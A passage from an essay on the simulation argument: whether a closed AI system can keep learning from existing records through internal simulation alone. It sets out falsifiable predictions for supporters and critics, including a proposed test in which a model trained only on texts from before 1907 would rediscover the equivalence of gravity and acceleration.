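Supporters of the simulation argument could explain away any plateau by saying that the simulation was not yet unlimited. For a real test, they would have to predict how much each tenfold increase in simulation should improve the system's performance. Suppose that, in several fields with rich records, three tenfold increases in a row then added almost nothing, and the system stopped near the level of the best specialists. If it had also solved the questions whose answers followed from the records, and several simulation methods had given the same result, supporters would have to accept that people had already found most of what could be learned from those records.

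Critics could explain away a success by saying the field was more like mathematics than they had thought, so they would have to say in advance which fields they consider empirical. If a closed system in one of those fields kept improving far past the point where specialists with the same records had stopped making progress, and later measurements confirmed its predictions, critics would have to give up the claim that more internal simulation adds little.

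A closed system could disprove Kelly's claim about the aging of cells by producing an explanation of aging that laboratories then confirmed. Zahavy's claim is just as easy to test. It would be false if a language model trained only on texts from before 1907, and given no hints, proposed that gravity and acceleration are equivalent and worked out the consequences.
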